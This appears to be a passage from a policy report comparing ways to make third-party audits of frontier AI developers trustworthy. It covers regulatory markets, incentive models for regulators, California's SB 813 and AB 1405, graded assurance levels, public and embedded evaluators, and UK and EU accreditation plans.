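In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. They revised the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to meet it and sell their services to developers. Every developer has to hire a regulator but can choose which one and can switch. A regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence.

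These regulators would do more than certify. One overseeing self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles, look for behaviour that makes accidents more likely, and require the company to change its software. Hadfield and Clark think such tools will have to improve as fast as AI does, which takes investment and risk-taking that governments are bad at. They argue that private companies would invest if they could sell the results.

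The proposal's most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license a company only if its approval of a model warranted "high confidence" that terrorists could not use the model to make certain toxins. The experts would at first decide case by case what counts as high confidence, with more specific measures to follow as they learned more.

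Each government could license the regulators it trusted, without having to agree on common rules with other governments. A developer could then sell in several countries through one regulator licensed by all of them. This would save evaluators' time, much as a shared audit would.

Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because all of them must meet the same target. That holds only if the government can tell whether each regulator has met it. The government can count car accidents, but it can't judge regulators by catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose the developers under a careful regulator have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and those under a careless one have a 5% chance. After ten years, the careless regulator, which may have charged less throughout, still has a 60% chance of a clean record, compared with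 90% for the careful one.

Hadfield and Clark want governments to check on regulators before accidents happen. They suggest reviewing random samples of a regulator's cases or attacking the systems it has approved. Governments could also test whether a regulator finds abilities planted in a model. These checks require governments to have their own specialists, and Hadfield and Clark concede that their design would reduce this need without removing it. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases in which governments relied on others to do the checking and oversaw them badly.

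Hadfield and Clark also point out that a government would supervise only five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. Frontier AI has about as many evaluators as developers, so that advantage disappears. They accept that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Even with ten developers and three regulators, revoking one regulator's licence would leave three or four developers looking for a replacement at the same time. The design seems better suited to the thousands of companies that deploy AI in cars, banks or hospitals, where governments can also measure the results.

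### How to reward a private regulator

Thorough testing costs more than careless testing, so a licensed regulator still has a reason to cut costs. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) used game theory to examine how a government could pay regulators to be thorough.

In the model, a regulator can invest in good tests, which cost 1 unit and catch 60% of unsafe developers, or save the money and catch none. Developers see this choice before deciding how safe to be. The government can pay the regulator in one of two ways. A "bounty" pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe developer. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays the regulator but takes the money back if it misses an unsafe developer. The table shows the regulator's average profit for a payment of 1.2 units, calculated from the model's formulas.

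| How developers behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the tests are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most because it covers the developers that regulation can influence. Under a bounty, a regulator with good tests deters these developers, so it catches nobody and loses the money it spent on the tests. A larger bounty doesn't help, since it would never be paid. Regulators therefore stop investing, and developers become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, only the regulator with good tests makes a profit, though a small one.

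The bottom row shows a remaining weakness. If developers have become safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, because there is no unsafe behaviour for it to miss. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, regulators sometimes grew complacent for this reason, and unsafe behaviour returned. Very generous payments reduce the problem, but they also lead to regulation that slows developers when the risks are low.

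In the model, the government always discovers an unsafe developer that the regulator missed. If we relax this assumption so that the government discovers it only with probability *q*, a careless regulator keeps the payment the rest of the time, and good tests pay off only if the payment is larger than 1/*q*. At a 50% chance of discovery the payment has to exceed 2 units, and at 10% it has to exceed 10. Bova and colleagues stress that vigilant incentives require the government to monitor the market closely. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 developers, far more than frontier AI has.

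The result is still a reason not to pay AI evaluators for each dangerous capability they find. Paying for accuracy in Gujarat avoided this problem, because auditors earned as much for correctly reporting a clean factory as for correctly reporting a dirty one.

### How California dropped the legal shield

A regulatory market requires developers to join, but two proposals from 2025 would make joining voluntary and offer protection from lawsuits as an incentive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would let developers opt in to supervision by licensed private bodies. In return, they would be protected from some claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball expected these bodies to recruit from the AI industry. To keep them independent, he suggested making staff sell their shares, barring recent industry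 employees from the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

The other proposal was California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced. Under the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and a certified developer would have gained an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts behind the claim are true. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the defence covered claims for personal injury and property damage, except where the harm came from intentional misconduct.

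A shield like this can be worth a lot to a developer even if the certifier is careless. If a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion judgment that the defence would defeat, the certificate is worth $10 million a year to it. The developer would then have a strong reason to choose the certifier most likely to pass it, and the people harmed would lose their compensation. Supporters could reply that the state would remove a lax certifier, and that few developers would volunteer for an audit that brought them nothing. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a shield is strongest for deliberate misuse by customers that even best practice could not have prevented. They warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

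The bill changed a great deal before it passed. By January 2026 it proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) listed Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. The California State Assembly's analysis refers to audits against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments of August 24 removed the commission and the state standards. BSA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed the removals but still considered a separate California framework premature.

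The governor signed what was left on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) differs from the 2025 version in several ways:

| | Bill of 2025 | Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates certifiers | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Length of a designation | Three years, renewable | Not stated |
| Risks | Bill names several, including cyberattacks and biological weapons | Certifier proposes its own methods and measures, and the agency judges them |
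| What a certificate does in court | Can defeat some claims | Counts as relevant evidence, but does not decide the case |

Hiring one of the new independent verification organizations (IVOs) is voluntary. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how IVOs must apply and what they must show. It must at least consider their ability to assess risks, technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the company they assess. An IVO may charge that company a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

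The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, which must take into account misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list is good, but someone has to notice a problem first, and the act doesn't provide for repeating any of an IVO's work. Each IVO will report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to say how many clients it passed. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports will arrive in 2029.

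The act's rule on evidence gives developers one reason to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, a developer can point to an audit that followed a standard the state has identified, and the other side can argue that the audit was careless. A thorough audit is therefore more useful in court than a shallow one, which was not true under the 2025 shield. Opposing lawyers would in effect recheck the audit, though only after someone had been harmed.

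Designation could also help new evaluators, because they could cite it as evidence of the competence that Illinois requires of its auditors. The timing is unfortunate, since the Illinois audit duty starts on the same day as California's deadline for its criteria.

### California's register of auditors

On the same day, the governor signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Under the final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from January 1, 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. A framework audit would probably count, but a test of a model's hacking ability might not.

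An auditor registers by paying a fee and supplying its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. An IVO will have to show much more. The register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse any auditor listed.

The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
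- It may not audit anything that it designed, built or ran for the client to a material extent.
- Nobody may seek, discuss or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

The ban on job talks closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can finish a favourable report and apply to the client days later. This is a weakness, but a longer ban would have discouraged some of the few specialists from becoming auditors.

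AB 1405 also makes thin assessments easier to spot. Each report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in the evidence or access it had. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

Enforcement depends mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish an employee who does. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Because registration is compulsory, a removed auditor could no longer perform covered audits in the state. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules, but the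 board's investigators have less expertise in AI than in accounting.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were only a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The laws seem more useful as preparation than as protection, because if California later required audits of frontier developers, it would already have a register, criteria and a way to remove bad auditors.

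### Graded assurance and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues, more than 40 people at evaluators, universities and policy groups, want each audit to have one of the four assurance levels described earlier. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The levels differ in how thorough the audit is and who may do it. One evaluator can carry out a level 1 audit. Level 2 requires accredited organisations, and at level 3 someone other than the developer must fund the audit. At level 4, independently selected teams check the same company. A certificate would lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to a model's safeguards.

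Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor may correctly find that a developer's main product is well protected but never see an internal version of the model that has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Anyone who relied on that audit to judge the whole company would be misled.

To ensure that level 2 audits deserve the label, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards for the government to approve, accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Because it would not be part of the government, it could pay enough to attract specialists.

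A supervisor that could withdraw accreditation would need to repeat far fewer assessments. In the earlier example, where a discovery cost a certifier a fifth of its revenue, the supervisor had to repeat more than 2.5 of each certifier's assessments a year. With three lead auditors for ten frontier developers, that is about eight repeats a year for ten audits, which is hardly practical. If an auditor lost its accreditation and all its revenue after a discovery, two repeats a year would be enough. At roughly $1 million for a level 2 audit, the annual cost of repeats would fall from $8 million to $2 million.

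That calculation depends on the supervisor's willingness to remove one of only three auditors. Prosecutors were reluctant to do this to KPMG, and the PCAOB's recent troubles show how vulnerable a supervisor is to a change of government. To reduce the political risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint and remove board members, funding could come from different sources, and many board seats could go to people from outside both AI development and auditing. This would make it harder for any one government to capture the body, but it would also make the body harder to set up.

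They admit it may take time. In the meantime, they want developers, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent watchdogs that would publish figures on the amount and quality of audit capacity at least every quarter. They suggest measuring, for example, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would need no new law and would show how much a developer could gain by shopping around for an auditor.

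Auditors also need some legal protection, because a small evaluator might refuse to audit the riskiest models if one lawsuit could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues support a "safe harbour" for auditors that work in good faith and follow good practice. They add that it must not result in neither the developer nor the auditor being liable for harm.

### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

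Stein and colleagues would divide the work between government and private auditors. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms, under public oversight, would audit governance and security and run the tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

This division comes from a comparison of nine industries. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where an accident could harm many outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was difficult and the information was sensitive. Public bodies in the US, for example, judge the evidence on cybersecurity at nuclear plants and collect part of it themselves. In large markets with many companies and less at stake, governments left more of the work to private auditors, which can grow faster.

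Public evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and developers can't switch to a different evaluator. Public evaluators' staff can hold security clearances, which makes it safer to show them how a model works or what information about weapons it can produce. These are strong reasons for public testing, particularly of risks that customers would never notice.

However, Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how well the nine systems in their comparison work. They assume a system tends to work when its auditors suit the risks of the industry. Hadfield and Clark would object that government engineers have little incentive to invent better tests. Pay is also a problem. Stein and colleagues give a salary of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, and a frontier evaluator could probably earn several times that at a developer.

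Splitting an audit into stages resolves part of this disagreement. Stein and colleagues distinguish developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can do each. A private evaluator could invent a test for hidden abilities, and a government team could run it on an unreleased model and judge the result. The government would need fewer people to invent tests, but it would still need people who could recognise a bad one. If the same government team tested every developer in the country, its mistakes would affect all of them, so someone else would need to repeat some of its work.

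### Certifying people, processes or firms in Britain

In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for "third-party AI assurance", its term for outside checks on AI systems. The government considered certifying the people who do the checks, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It preferred to start with the people, because standards for the processes were still immature and an accreditor such as UKAS would have needed settled standards to assess the firms. It planned to bring together professional bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a skills framework. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

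Certifying people first makes sense when methods change quickly, because a researcher who understands how tests can give misleading results can still use that knowledge when the next model needs different tests. Personal certificates also let small evaluators compete with large firms, since a qualified person can join either.

But a qualified person may work for a firm that is afraid to lose a client. A personal certificate helps with this problem only if a professional body can revoke it, because an evaluator whose career could end over a slanted report has a reason to resist the client's wishes. The British plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics, which doesn't yet give evaluators that reason. Faveri and colleagues' warning also applies here, because the bodies that issue the certificates may compete by making them easier to get.

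The roadmap was also written for the whole AI assurance market, which by the government's count already included more than 500 firms in Britain. Most of these firms have little to do with frontier models. The plan could therefore greatly help companies that deploy AI but at first do very little for the audits that are hardest to staff.

### Accreditation by the EU AI Office

Under the EU's code of practice, the developer largely decides which outside evaluators are qualified. Policy researchers have proposed that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, should accredit evaluators itself. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak evaluator, or to skip the external tests by claiming it could not find a qualified one.

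The AI Office would have an advantage over an ordinary accreditor because it could compare an accredited evaluator's report with the Commission's own results. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. But it may do this only when documents leave doubt about whether a developer complies, or to investigate risks on a European scale, so checking evaluators' reports at random might need a change in the law.

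An official list could also come too early. The first evaluators on it would gain a lead like the one UL had in American workplaces, and an office with few specialists could take as long as OSHA did to admit the next ones. Narrow, temporary accreditations would limit the damage. The AI Office could accredit an evaluator only for biological risks and only for two years, then test it with planted models before renewing. Developers would presumably still choose from the list and pay, so accreditation alone would not stop evaluators from wanting to be hired again.

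### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator may notice things that a visitor can't, such as a skipped test, an internal model with no safeguards, or employees who don't believe the official account of an incident. It also doesn't have to learn how the company works before each new release.

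Progress since then has been uneven, with broad access for METR at Anthropic and four narrower projects at OpenAI. The developer selects the evaluator, sets most of the terms and can decline to renew the arrangement. No outside body checks the evaluator's work.

People who spend every day with a developer's staff may also start to think like them, since they eat lunch together, hear the reasons for every delay, and may hope to work there one day. An evaluator whose only team works at one developer has little other business to protect, which is the worst position under the honesty condition.

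Nuclear safety inspection is a partial model for AI evaluation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The plants pay fees to the commission, but they can't choose their inspectors or remove them for being strict. AI evaluators could rotate too, perhaps every year or two because the field changes quickly. Rotation would also spread knowledge between developers, if the evaluators kept each company's secrets.

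A regulator would still have to choose the evaluator instead of the developer, and a voluntary promise can't make that happen. Embedding a team at every frontier developer would also probably occupy most of the specialists now available, leaving few to repeat other evaluators' work.

### The designs compared

The table rates how far each design would help with the problems examined in this report:

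- Capacity: does it add skilled evaluators or save their time?
- Payment: does it stop an evaluator's income from depending on the developer's goodwill?
- Shared error: does it make it likelier that someone else catches an evaluator's mistake?
- Removal: could someone remove a bad evaluator without leaving developers stranded?
- Shopping: does it stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator?
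- Supervision: does anyone check whether the evaluator's verdicts are right?

An asterisk marks a rating based on judgement about how the design would work in practice. The others follow fairly directly from the text of the law, proposal or agreement. Several designs could be combined. Random assignment or pooled payment, as in Gujarat, could improve the payment and shopping ratings of any design that relies on private evaluators.

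| Design | Capacity | Payment | Shared error | Removal | Shopping | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Good* | Poor | Fair* | Fair* | Poor* | Fair* |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Fair* | Poor | Poor | Fair* | Poor | Fair* |
| Graded assurance with an auditor of auditors | Fair* | Fair (good from level 3) | Fair (good at level 4) | Fair* | Fair* | Good |
| Public bodies for sensitive tests | Poor* | Good | Poor* | Poor* | Good | Fair* |
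| Certified individuals (UK) | Fair* | Poor | Poor* | Good* | Poor* | Poor* |
| Accreditation by the EU AI Office | Poor* | Poor* | Fair* | Fair* | Fair* | Good* |
| Embedded evaluators | Poor* | Fair* | Poor* | Poor* | Poor | Poor |
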